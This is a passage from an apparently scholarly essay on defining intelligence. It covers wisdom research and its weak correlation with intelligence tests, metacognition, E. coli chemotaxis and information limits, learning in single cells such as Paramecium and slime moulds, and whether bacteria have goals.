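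A task force of wisdom researchers agreed in 2019 on a common model that combines the reasoning strategies with a moral foundation. That foundation consists of balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing the truth and recognising a shared humanity. The model fits ordinary usage better than one based on reasoning alone, since few people would call a skilful swindler wise for seeing things from his victims' perspective. But the moral foundation doesn't follow from reasoning well about conflicts.

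### How psychologists measure wisdom

Some researchers pose a dilemma and have coders rate the answers. In the Berlin procedure, participants think aloud about a problem such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained coders rate what they say on the five kinds of knowledge and judgement that the Berlin group considers essential to wisdom. Grossmann's participants read about a conflict between people or groups and describe how they think it will develop, and coders rate their reasoning on six dimensions.

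Other researchers use questionnaires. One of these, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, asks people whether they agree that it is better not to know too much about things that can't be changed. Questionnaires are cheaper, and they can cover feelings and habits that may not show in an answer to a dilemma. But a wise person who knows her limits may rate herself lower than a foolish person who doesn't notice his. Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between scores on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale and measures of how much people tend to present themselves favourably.

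Different measures of wisdom also correlate only weakly with each other, usually between 0.2 and 0.4, which Dong and colleagues consider much too low for measures of the same thing. Most of the studies come from rich Western countries.

None of these procedures directly tests whether someone has chosen good final goals for her own life. The nearest evidence concerns personal values. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six wisdom measures with a survey of what people care about, and the results depended heavily on the measure. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale had six significant correlations with values, a questionnaire about self-transcendence had five, and an interview about a difficult event had one. The other three measures had none after a correction for multiple comparisons. The correlations mostly fit the idea that wise people care about others. Two measures correlated with benevolence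 and concern for everyone's welfare, and two with caring less about power and security.

### Correlations with intelligence tests

Dong and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 samples of people. They separated *crystallised* intelligence, which includes vocabulary and practical knowledge, from *fluid* intelligence, which covers processing speed and reasoning about unfamiliar patterns.

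| What the studies compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All wisdom measures with all intelligence tests | 0.115 | 0.061 to 0.170 |
| Rated answers, all kinds | 0.148 | 0.091 to 0.205 |
| Berlin dilemmas | 0.224 | 0.168 to 0.280 |
| Grossmann's conflicts | 0.046 | −0.014 to 0.107 |
| Questionnaires | 0.034 | −0.046 to 0.113 |
| All wisdom measures with crystallised intelligence | 0.213 | 0.150 to 0.276 |
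| All wisdom measures with fluid intelligence | 0.065 | 0.003 to 0.127 |

These correlations are weak. If we pick two people at random and scores follow the usual bell curves, a correlation of 0.115 means that the person with the higher intelligence score also has the higher wisdom score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the Berlin figure, it is about 57%. Wisdom correlated more strongly with openness to new ideas and experiences (0.29) and hardly at all with age (0.04).

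Publication bias probably doesn't explain the overall figure, because published and unpublished studies both averaged 0.115. The Berlin and crystallised figures may be higher partly because the tasks overlap. Thinking aloud about a teenager's marriage plans requires words and general knowledge, which vocabulary and practical-knowledge tests also measure.

The figure for fluid intelligence may be low partly because the tests are narrow. In the interview with Greenberg, Bach says that people taking a typical pattern test look for regularities among symbols, but that the world also contains agents, which are much harder to model because they change their internal state. The girl, her parents and her boyfriend all have their own plans and will react to any advice they get. Someone who is excellent at completing patterns might still be poor at predicting what they will do.

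### What a low correlation can show

These numbers give little reason to exclude wisdom from intelligence, because a correlation describes how people differ from one another, not what a concept should include. A decathlon would still include both the shot put and the 1,500 metres if good throwers were no better than anyone else at running. A high correlation wouldn't show that wisdom is part of intelligence either, since the lengths of people's left and right legs are almost perfectly correlated and neither leg is part of the other.

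A low correlation also doesn't show that wisdom is possible without intelligence. Everyone in these studies was intelligent enough to understand a dilemma and talk about it. Similarly, the tallest professional basketball players may not be the best, but nearly all professional players are tall.

Intelligence tests also miss some traits that affect how well people achieve their goals. The psychologist Keith Stanovich found that some reasoning biases correlate only weakly with scores on tests of cognitive ability. One of them is *myside bias*, the tendency to be less critical of evidence that supports what one already believes. Suppose the pebble-sorter's scales are faulty, but he is proud of them and explains away every sign of the fault. He will sort pebbles badly, however well he does on a test of abstract patterns. His bias makes him worse at achieving his goal, so it lowers his intelligence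 in Legg and Hutter's sense, even though the test doesn't detect it.

Stanovich prefers to keep the word "intelligence" for roughly what the tests measure and to call the rest rationality. Legg and Hutter's definition covers much of both. The data don't support one usage over the other, because both sides can accept that high test scores and freedom from bias often don't go together.

The correlations do help with Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness. If two abilities nearly always go together, we can infer a good deal about each from a single combined score. If they don't, someone with a middling score might be intelligent but unwise, or the reverse, and we would want to know which. The weak correlations are therefore a reason to report wisdom separately, though they would be a better reason if the measures of wisdom agreed with each other. The Berlin dilemmas correlate about as well with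 intelligence tests as some wisdom measures do with each other.

### A species that ruins its own surroundings

Sternberg draws a more radical conclusion than Stanovich from the limits of intelligence tests. In his later work on "adaptive intelligence", he argues that intelligence means adapting to the world in a broad sense, which includes keeping it habitable. In his view, a species that ruins its living conditions is not acting intelligently, even if its members solve abstract problems brilliantly.

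The obvious objection is that counting wisdom as part of intelligence redefines the word. People have long called someone intelligent while deploring how she used her intelligence. If a chemist designs a profitable product that poisons a river, we can describe what she did without denying that she is good at chemistry. Carnap's standards allow a redefinition, such as the zoologists' redefinition of "fish", if the new meaning is useful enough to make up for the change. Here we would lose a convenient way to say that capable people are doing something disastrous.

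Sternberg's view is more persuasive when the people involved want to avoid the disaster. Most people who damage their environment want their grandchildren to have somewhere to live. If they fail to see that their actions work against this, they are bad at achieving their own goals, and we can call that unintelligent without redefining intelligence.

But a group can ruin its surroundings without any member making this kind of mistake. Suppose ten people fish in the same lake. Anyone who overfishes gains 5 pounds, but the damage costs each of the ten, including him, 1 pound. Whatever the others do, he ends up 4 pounds better off than if he hadn't overfished. If all ten overfish, each gains 5 pounds and loses 10. The group is then 50 pounds worse off, even though each member chose the action that paid him best.

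If we treat the group as an agent with the goal of making money, it has done badly. But its members may be intelligent and lack only an enforceable agreement. They might also have avoided the loss if they had cared about one another, as Sternberg's balance theory recommends, but then they would have had different goals. So the fate of a species is a poor guide to the intelligence of its members, and survival is itself a flawed measure of success.

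### Wisdom as metacognition

Johnson and colleagues connect wisdom to performance more closely. In their account, people need wisdom for intractable problems, which resist calculation, but not for textbook problems, which have a correct answer and supply the information needed to find it. They consider the most important part of wisdom to be metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking.

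They give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. Daphne has plenty of rules of thumb, but two of them conflict, since she could trust her own judgement or trust whoever is better informed. Metacognition has three jobs here:

- getting the right information, which in this case means noticing that she doesn't understand the symptoms and asking someone who might;
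- choosing between strategies that give conflicting advice;
- checking the result, so that she can reconsider if the colleague's suggestion turns out to make no sense for this patient.

Johnson and colleagues list seven things that can make a problem intractable, five of which concern the world or the effort of dealing with it. Someone may be unable to list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities, tiny differences at the start may have huge effects, the underlying process may keep changing, the situation may be far outside her experience, or the best answer may take too much computation. Coping with any of these already counts toward intelligence under a definition based on achieving goals, and under Wang's definition.

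The other two concern values. A choice may involve values that have no common scale, or it may change what the person wants, as having a child often does. Neither has a counterpart in Legg and Hutter's framework, where rewards are fixed numbers. So most of what Johnson and colleagues call wisdom is already part of intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals. The rest is mainly the old problem of choosing and revising goals.

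#### Scoring self-knowledge

The part of wisdom that overlaps with intelligence can be measured, at least in simple cases. Suppose an agent faces 100 questions and gets 1 point for a right answer, loses 2 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines to answer. If it answers everything and gets 70 right, it scores 70 − 60 = 10. Now suppose it can sort the questions into 60 where it is right 90% of the time and 40 where it is right 40% of the time. Answering raises its expected score only when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so it should answer the 60 and decline the rest. It then gets 54 right and 6 wrong, and scores 54 − 12 = 42. It scores higher because it can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, even though it knows no more about the subject.

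Johnson and colleagues thought AI systems were particularly weak at this. In a May 2025 version of their paper, they say language models often made up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and had trouble judging their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. These claims describe the systems of the time and don't show a permanent limit. The proposed remedies include having a system pause and reconsider when its confidence falls below some threshold, and training a separate module to criticise its reasoning.

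Testing the rest of wisdom is harder. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting from tasks psychologists use with people and rewriting them so that a model can't rely on examples from its training data. They would also add dilemmas a machine might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Human raters would score the answers, or other models would if their ratings agreed with the human ones. The paper reports no results from such a test.

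They also want the score to depend on the reasoning as well as the outcome, because an answer can please a judge for the wrong reasons. This would depart from Legg and Hutter, who count only what an agent achieves. There is a good practical case for it, since in a real dilemma we rarely find out what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, so a single outcome is poor evidence of good judgement. But raters can mistake a show of humility for real humility. A system that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer might impress them, but it would gain nothing on the 100 questions, where it has to know *which* answers are doubtful.

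#### Good metacognition and bad ends

An agent with excellent metacognition can still pursue a worthless or harmful goal. The pebble-sorter could know exactly how far to trust his scales, consult a geologist about doubtful stones, and plan for storms. Knowing the limits of his abilities makes a swindler more successful at swindling.

Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful, citing evidence that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good and cooperate more. They suggest that wise machines might do the same. But people learn to take other perspectives while growing up among others whose feelings and approval matter to them, and a machine might acquire the skill without coming to care about others. The paper's open questions include the possibility that someone could use wise AI for malicious ends.

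Johnson and colleagues also argue against simply building the right ends into machines, because people disagree about values, and values have changed so much even in recent history that locking in today's might prevent later improvement. They would rather give machines good strategies for handling disagreement, such as a bias against acting when an action would be harmful by one of several conflicting human norms. This avoids having to rank everyone's final goals, but it still relies on a judgement about ends. A preference for inaction gives more weight to the harm an agent does than to the harm it fails to prevent, and people also disagree about whether that is right.

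## What can a bacterium do?

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nervous system, but it finds its way to food, and biologists know in unusual detail how it does so.

### Runs and tumbles

*Chemotaxis* is movement toward or away from a chemical. *E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When all their motors turn one way, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight path, called a run. When a motor reverses, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles, ending up pointed in a roughly random direction. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

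The cell can approach food only by changing how often it tumbles. It can't steer, so *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* calls "chemokinesis" a more accurate term. If the concentration of an attractive chemical has been rising, the cell is less likely to tumble, so runs toward the chemical last longer than runs away from it. Suppose a cell could move only left or right, and its runs lasted 1.1 seconds toward food and 0.9 seconds away from it. It would gain a net 0.2 seconds of swimming toward the food every 2 seconds, so it would approach at a tenth of its swimming speed.

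*E. coli* compares concentrations over time because it is too short to learn much by comparing its front with its back. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured a typical swimming speed of about 23 micrometres, or some ten body lengths, a second. In the steepest gradient they used, the concentration differed by only about 0.08% between the two ends of a cell, but it would rise by about 0.9% every second for a cell swimming straight up the gradient.

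### From receptor to motor

The signal passes from the receptors to the motors in four steps:

1. Molecules of the attractant bind to receptors on the cell's surface. *E. coli* has five types of receptor, which respond to different chemicals and conditions. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, puts the total at more than 10,000 per cell, and most of them sit in a cluster at one end.
2. Binding makes an enzyme attached to the receptors, CheA, less active. This takes about a twentieth of a second.
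3. CheA normally attaches phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. When CheA is less active, the amount of CheY with phosphate falls quickly, because another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate.
4. CheY with phosphate drifts through the cell and binds to the motors, which makes them more likely to reverse. When there is less of it, the motors reverse less often and the cell keeps running.

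A slower process makes the cell respond to changes in concentration rather than to the concentration itself. Without it, CheA would stay inactive in a rich patch of food, and the cell would swim straight out the other side. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. Another enzyme removes the tags, and works faster when CheA is active. When a rise in attractant makes CheA less active, tags therefore build up until CheA returns to its usual level of activity.

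This resetting, a form of *sensory adaptation*, also gives the cell its memory. The number of tags lags behind the concentration, so it reflects conditions over the last several seconds, while the molecules bound to the receptors reflect current conditions. CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two.

Mattingly and colleagues measured how CheA responds to a small, sudden rise in attractant. The size of the response after $t$ seconds closely follows

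$$K(t) = G\,e^{-t/\tau_2}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau_1}\right)$$

where $G$ sets the strength of the response, $\tau_1$ is the reaction time of about 0.05 seconds and $\tau_2$ is the adaptation time of about 10 seconds. The response is almost at full strength after a quarter of a second. About 36% of it is left after ten seconds and 5% after thirty.

Adaptation also keeps the cell sensitive over a wide range of background concentrations. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) measured the response to aspartate, a strong attractant, at three backgrounds. When the background rose from 1 to 10 micromolar, the response to the same absolute increase fell to about a ninth, so a 10% increase had much the same effect at either level. This no longer holds below about 0.8 micromolar. At 0.1 micromolar, the response to a 10% increase was only about a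 seventh as strong as at 1 micromolar.

Sensory adaptation differs from learning because it doesn't store a new association or skill. A minute after a rise in aspartate, a bacterium retains almost no trace of it and responds to the next rise just as it did to the first.

### How much the cell knows about its direction

A cell would benefit from knowing, before each possible tumble, whether it is heading up or down the gradient. Knowing this reliably would take one *bit* of information, the amount needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A cell makes about one run per second, so it would need about one bit per second.

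The 2021 study found that cells get far less. Mattingly and colleagues counted only the information that flows from the chemical to the cell. Even a cell that ignored every chemical would show a correlation between its movements and the concentrations around it, because swimming takes it to new places. The researchers tracked swimming cells to learn what changes in concentration a cell meets. They also fixed hundreds of cells in place, raised and lowered the attractant's concentration by 10%, and used fluorescent proteins to follow CheA's activity in each cell. The attractant was a relative of aspartate that *E. coli* can't use as food.

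The measurements imply that a typical cell gets between 0.002 and 0.035 bits of information per second in gradients where the concentration changed over distances of 2.5 to 10 millimetres. A hint that is right 56% of the time carries about 0.01 bits, so a cell in the middle of that range does only slightly better than guessing.

But a cell can still climb a gradient this way. Mattingly and colleagues derived an upper limit on how fast any cell that runs and tumbles can climb with a given amount of information:

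$$\frac{v_{\text{climb}}}{v_{\text{swim}}} \le F\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2 \times I}{12\,D_r}}$$

Here $I$ is the information in bits per second, and $D_r$ describes how quickly collisions with water molecules turn the cell off course. $F$ depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and is 0.53 for a typical cell. With 0.01 bits per second, a cell could climb at up to 6% of its swimming speed. Because of the square root, it would need four times as much information to climb twice as fast.

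The team then watched cells in real gradients and found that they climbed at 66% of the limit, give or take 5 percentage points. So *E. coli* acts on most of the useful information it has. This is impressive for a single cell, although it makes only one kind of decision.

One possible reason cells don't get more information is that molecules arrive at their receptors at random. The physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had shown that this randomness limits how accurately any cell can measure a concentration, and they and others argued that bacteria come close to the limit. At a background of 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules of aspartate reach the receptor cluster every second, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 350, or 0.3%.

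The 2025 study found that *E. coli* is far from the limit. In very shallow gradients, CheA's activity contained at most about 1.4% of the information that an ideal observer could get from the arriving molecules. The figure rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, but only because the ideal observer had little left to learn there. Even cells near the top of the population's range were only about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell. *E. coli* makes good use of the signal it has, but that signal is poor, mostly because of slow fluctuations inside the cell's own signalling system.

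Bacteria can also pick a direction when several chemicals pull them different ways. *Cell consciousness* (Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few molecular reactions account for the whole process, including choices of direction, and that a fairly simple system of equations describes them. Lyon warns that such descriptions can hide a lot. Each flagellum has about 40 binding sites for CheY with phosphate attached, and she says that sorting a bacterium's behaviour into runs and tumbles, then averaging over a population, is like studying people by recording only whether they are walking or standing. Both views may be right, since simple equations can produce varied behaviour, and genetically identical cells do differ in how often they tumble.

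### Preparing for a change that hasn't happened yet

Through chemotaxis, bacteria respond to what is happening now or happened a few seconds ago. The best evidence that they also prepare for the future comes from two experiments on *E. coli*'s genes.

When an animal swallows an *E. coli* cell, the cell usually moves from a cool place with plenty of oxygen to a warm place with very little. Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether the bacterium's genes reflect this transition in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (2008). They changed temperature and oxygen separately and compared which genes became more or less active. According to *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, either change alone switched on both the genes for coping with heat and those for coping with low oxygen.

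To test whether the two responses share machinery that can't be separated, the researchers let populations evolve under repeated heat shocks while oxygen stayed high. With warmth no longer followed by a lack of oxygen, the bacteria lost the link between the two responses but could still survive heat, so the link wasn't a chemical necessity.

*E. coli* meets lactose in the upper part of the intestine and maltose further down, about three hours later according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) found that lactose switched on some of the genes for digesting maltose as well as those for lactose, but maltose didn't switch on the lactose genes. If the bacterium simply reacted to sugar in general, we would expect the effect to run both ways. Mitchell and colleagues also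 showed that meeting the first stimulus improved the bacteria's fitness when the second arrived. They found the same pattern in yeast, where early stresses in fermentation prepare the cells for later ones, but later stresses don't prepare them for earlier ones.

They also found that *E. coli* strains that had evolved in the laboratory with lactose but no maltose had lost the anticipatory response. In both studies, a link that probably formed over a very long history in animal guts disappeared during a laboratory experiment. Natural selection can easily work this fast if the link reduces fitness. If a mutant without the link left 5% more descendants per generation, its descendants would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 280 generations, or around six weeks at seven generations a day.

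No individual bacterium has to learn the link between lactose and maltose. At some point, a mutation may have let lactose slightly activate the maltose genes. Cells with the mutation were quicker to use maltose when it arrived, so they left more descendants. In a flask with lactose but no maltose, these cells waste energy making proteins they don't need, and mutants without the link take over. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to Pavlov's dogs, but a dog that keeps hearing a bell without getting food stops salivating within its own lifetime, while bacteria lose the link over generations. Robinson and colleagues conclude that there is no convincing evidence that individual bacteria learn as the dog does.

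It is also unclear how common this kind of anticipation is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it may be ubiquitous, but *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a search for it in *Shewanella oneidensis*, a species that lives in water and sediment. Of 203 pairs of growth conditions, only two gave statistically significant signs that one condition prepared the bacterium for the other. In the clearer case, cells growing on amino acids turned on genes for growing on gelatin, probably because they can't tell the two apart. A gene that turns on early may therefore not be a sign of anticipation. But the search is only weak evidence against the *E. coli* results, because we should expect anticipation only between conditions that regularly follow each other in nature, and most of the pairs tested probably don't.

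Other bacteria do prepare for regular changes. Late in an infection, the cholera bacterium switches on genes it will need in the water outside its host. Some cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have an internal clock with a cycle of about a day. Each cell inherits the clock but keeps time for itself. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes cells that photosynthesise by day and begin making an enzyme for capturing nitrogen just before dark, because the oxygen from photosynthesis would stop the enzyme from working.

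### Memory that passes to daughter cells

Bacteria can also carry traces of recent experience across generations without mutation. When *E. coli* grows on lactose, it makes proteins for taking up and digesting the sugar. If researchers switch the cells to glucose, they stop making these proteins but don't destroy the ones they have. Each division splits the remaining proteins between two daughter cells. If lactose returns soon enough, the descendants can start using it with less delay, even if they have never been exposed to it themselves.

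This memory fades quickly, because after ten divisions each descendant has only about a thousandth of the original proteins. It is also limited to the sugar that the ancestors used. Leftover lactose proteins make a cell better prepared for lactose, but the cell has not learned that some other signal predicts lactose.

### Habituation in larger cells

Some single cells other than bacteria seem to do more than this. They include ciliates such as *Paramecium* and *Stentor*, which swim or feed with rows of tiny hairs called cilia. A *Paramecium* has a nucleus, eats bacteria, and can have a hundred thousand times the volume of an *E. coli* cell, so we can infer little from its abilities about what a bacterium can do.

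The simplest kind of learning that researchers report in such cells is *habituation*, in which an organism gradually stops responding to a repeated, harmless stimulus. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped ciliate, contracts when something jolts it, but contracts less often if the jolts continue. Sensory adaptation or fatigue could also cause this decline, so researchers look for evidence against both, such as a continued response to a different stimulus.

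*Stentor* can also change how it responds. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he kept irritating the species *Stentor roeseli*, it first bent away, then changed the beating of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go of its surface and swam off. Later researchers failed to reproduce this, and most experts dismissed it. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the failed attempt had used a different species of *Stentor*, and that a 2019 experiment with the right one supported Jennings. The behaviour is real, but it is less clear whether to call it learning. The cell's state changes, but it might simply be working through a fixed list of responses.

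Slime moulds are larger still. *Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow organism that creeps over damp surfaces in search of bacteria and yeast. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reports that it can cover 900 square centimetres and contain millions of nuclei, yet is technically one cell. A piece cut from it reorganises itself into an independent slime mould within minutes.

Researchers test habituation by making a slime mould cross a bridge coated with a bitter but harmless substance, such as quinine, to reach food. The mould crosses slowly at first, but after several days it crosses about as fast as it would a plain bridge.

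The slime mould also uses its surroundings as a memory. It leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid places that already have slime, so it doesn't keep searching the same ground. In one test, it had to get out of a U-shaped trap to reach sugar on the other side. In some trials, the researchers first covered the whole dish with slime so that the cell couldn't distinguish its own trail.

Slime moulds are also famous for solving mazes. In the best-known experiment, one spread through an entire maze that had food at two points, then withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube connected the food by the shortest path. Reid attributes this to many small parts of the cell expanding and contracting in rhythm. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker, and the others shrink. He cautions that these experiments don't test learning, because nobody gives the same slime mould the same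 maze twice.

### Can a single cell learn an association?

A stricter test is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a neutral signal, such as a bell, predicts something that matters to it, such as food. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tried to show this in *Paramecium*. She repeatedly lowered a wire into a drop of fluid containing the cells, and on every third trial she coated the wire with bacteria, their food. After this training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Untrained cells and cells exposed only to a clean wire didn't show this increase. In later work, she reported that the effect could last up to 12 hours.

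Gelber's critics thought the cells were responding to leftover food. Donald Jensen found many bacteria near where the wire had been. Gelber replied that she stirred the fluid between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Another team then repeated her procedure and got the same basic effect, but it disappeared if they stirred the fluid vigorously just before the final test. They took this as evidence that bacteria near the wire had been attracting the cells.

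Gershman and colleagues defend Gelber by suggesting that stirring spread the food and so broke its connection with the wire. Breaking such a connection is known to weaken conditioning in animals. This explanation is possible, but animals usually need repeated experience of food without the signal before they stop responding, and these cells were stirred only once. Leftover bacteria seem a simpler explanation. But vigorous stirring may also have disturbed the cells too much for them to show what they had learned. One psychologist remarked that a well-trained rat might also refuse to run a maze right after being shaken. Moving trained cells into fresh fluid and letting them settle before the test would better separate the explanations.

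*Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* is more sceptical than Gershman and colleagues, and considers many of the older studies hard to interpret because they lack proper controls. In one series of experiments, *Paramecium* got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downward, which looked like learning. But in a later test with *Stentor*, the cells swam downward more often even when the exit was at the top.

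A 1979 experiment that paired a vibration with an unpleasant stimulus is harder to dismiss. *Paramecium* came to avoid the vibration, but not when the researchers presented the two at random times, so that the vibration predicted nothing. The cells had to be sensitive to the pairing, and leftover bacteria can't explain the result. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019) has since reported conditioning in another kind of large cell. Gershman and colleagues call Gelber's results convincing, which seems too strong, but the case for conditioning in *Paramecium* doesn't depend on her work alone.

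The table sorts these abilities by where researchers have found them. It lists having a link between two signals, which a single bacterium can inherit, separately from acquiring such a link.

| Ability | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|
| Climbing a chemical gradient | One bacterium |
| Comparing the present with the last several seconds | One bacterium |
| Resetting sensitivity to the current background | One bacterium |
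| Responding to one signal by preparing for another, through inherited wiring | Bacterial populations, whose members inherit the response |
| Acquiring or losing such a link | Bacterial lineages only, through mutation and selection |
| Starting sooner on a sugar that recent ancestors used | Bacterial lineages only, for a few generations |
| Habituating to a harmless stimulus, as distinct from sensory adaptation | Other cells only: *Stentor* and slime moulds |
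| Using a trail to avoid ground already searched | Other cells only: slime moulds |
| Learning within a lifetime that one signal predicts another | Other cells only, and disputed: *Paramecium* and amoebae |
| The same kind of learning in one bacterium | Not shown |

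## Are bacteria intelligent?

Legg and Hutter mention bacteria while explaining why it is hard to test the intelligence of animals. Psychologists can check an intelligence test for children by seeing whether it predicts how well they later do at school, but it isn't obvious what a test for animals should predict. If it should predict survival or the number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth, a conclusion Legg and Hutter expect the reader to find absurd.

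Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, accepts that everything alive, including bacteria, is intelligent by definition. He argues that our idea of intelligence comes from living things, and that for a living thing intelligence is the ability to survive. Reflexes and instincts count as long as they serve the organism. In his view, every living species is smart enough for its current niche, and extra brain tissue takes a lot of resources and helps mainly when conditions are unstable.

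### Whose survival?

If everything alive is intelligent, we can't use the definition to judge which living things are more intelligent than others. We could make intelligence a matter of degree by counting survivors, but then bacteria would rank far above humans, since there are roughly 10<sup>30</sup> of them and about eight billion of us.

Bacterial lineages survive extremely well, but individual bacteria survive rather poorly. A bacterium reproduces by dividing in two. If a fraction $p$ of new cells live long enough to divide, each generation is $2p$ times the size of the last, so a population can stay the same size only if $p$ is a half. On average, then, half of all new cells die without dividing, while well over nine in ten newborn children reach adulthood.

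Survival also depends on much besides intelligence. Some bacteria survive harsh conditions by turning into spores, which can last for years while almost inactive. If survival were the measure of intelligence, a bacterium would become more intelligent by shutting down. McCarthy's definition avoids this result because it counts only the computational part of achieving goals, and a spore survives mostly because of its tough coat.

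Bacteria as a group live in a wide range of environments, including hot springs, sea ice, soil and guts, but no single cell can live in all of them. *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium from hot springs, grows best at about 70°C and not at all below about 40°C. *E. coli* grows best at 37°C and stops growing a little below 50°C. An argument that bacteria are intelligent because they live in many environments would therefore apply to the group rather than to any one cell.

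A wall of keys isn't an agent, because it can't pick the right key. A lineage comes closer, because natural selection does the picking. Bruiger compares the way selection weeds out a species' poor solutions to the way experience weeds out an individual's. We could therefore treat a lineage as a slow learner that learns through the deaths of many of its members. *E. coli* lineages lost the link between lactose and maltose when it stopped being useful, although no single cell learned anything. But if we credit the bacterial lineage with what selection achieved, we have to do the same for the human lineage. A fair comparison is between one cell and one person, so only the range of environments that a single cell can handle should count.

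Lyon distinguishes bacteria that are ecological generalists from those that are specialists, and thinks the generalists especially are flexible in how they respond. But Legg and Hutter's informal definition concerns the ability to achieve goals, so whether a flexible cell counts as intelligent also depends on whether it has goals.

### Does a cell have goals?

In the late 1950s David Rogers, a biologist at Vanderbilt University, filmed a white blood cell crawling after a single *Staphylococcus aureus* bacterium among red blood cells. The bacterium zigzags, and the white cell follows until it engulfs it. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) introduces its subject with this film and notes that biologists have no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises.

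The bacterium in the film looks like a fugitive chased by a hunter, but it isn't fleeing. *S. aureus* has no flagella and can't swim, so something else is pushing it about. One might conclude that the white cell isn't really hunting either, and that we see goals in both cells only because we are used to seeing them in other people. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) asks more generally whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or merely a term that observers ascribe to them.

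#### Goals as useful descriptions

The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. Matuschak summarises his reasoning in *Rich Sutton*. McCarthy's definition of intelligence mentions achieving goals, so it needs an account of what it means to have a goal. Sutton borrows Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when we understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Having a goal is then a relation between a system and someone trying to understand it.

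Sutton's example is a thermostat. The people who live in the house do best to think of it as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. According to gigasquid's *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), McCarthy went further and ascribed to a thermostat three beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

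Dennett's test works quite well on the film. It implies that the white cell has a goal and the bacterium doesn't. If we say that the white cell is after the bacterium, we can predict that the white cell will turn when the bacterium moves. But saying that the bacterium wants to escape adds nothing to what we could already predict from the way its surroundings jostle it.

*E. coli* passes too, at least for some purposes. We can predict where the cells in a dish will gather by saying that they seek food. But to explain why a mutant never tumbles, a biologist has to look at CheY, the protein that carries the signal to the motors.

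But the goal has to be described accurately. In Mattingly and colleagues' experiments, *E. coli* climbed gradients of a chemical that it can't use as food. Describing the cell as seeking food would wrongly predict that it ignores this chemical, so it is more accurate to say that it seeks aspartate and molecules like it. Similarly, a thermostat's goal is, strictly speaking, to keep its own sensor warm rather than the room, because if someone holds a candle under it, it turns the heating off while the room gets colder.

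On Sutton's account, a bacterium has goals, but so does a thermostat. Sutton is explaining the word "goal" rather than proposing a test of intelligence, so this isn't a flaw in the account. But anyone who wants to distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat needs a reason other than that the bacterium has goals.

#### Goals that come from staying alive

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, offer such a reason. They argue that a genuine agent has to meet three conditions:

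- it marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary;
- it is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings;
- it regulates this activity according to norms that come from its own organisation.

They use the words "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple cases. A person whose hands shake because of Parkinson's disease meets the first two conditions, but the shaking serves no norm. A kitten being warmed by its mother has a norm, since it needs to stay within a certain temperature range, but the mother regulates the temperature. A bacterium meets all three conditions if its swimming depends on its metabolism.

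The norms come from a living thing's need to keep rebuilding itself. A cell falls apart if it stops taking in food, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad, regardless of what an observer thinks. This means a cell can fail, for example by not finding food, in a way that a planet following the laws of nature can't.

A thermostat doesn't meet the third condition. A person chose the temperature, and the thermostat will last just as long whether the setting is 15 degrees or 25. The account also excludes a candle flame. The flame keeps itself going for a while by melting wax and drawing in air, but it does nothing to compensate when a draught could put it out.

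Barandiaran and colleagues' account can also explain mistakes. When *E. coli* swims toward a chemical it can't digest, they can say that the cell has made a mistake, because it needs food, whereas Sutton's approach suggests that we should redescribe the cell's goal. The thermostat above a candle, by contrast, is wrong only by the homeowner's standard.

One objection to relying on observers is that an observer is an agent too. If a system is an individual only because some observer treats it as one, we have to ask what makes the observer an individual, and so on forever. The objection is good against the claim that observers *make* things into agents, but weaker against Sutton, who can treat "goal" as a useful description and apply it to observers as well.

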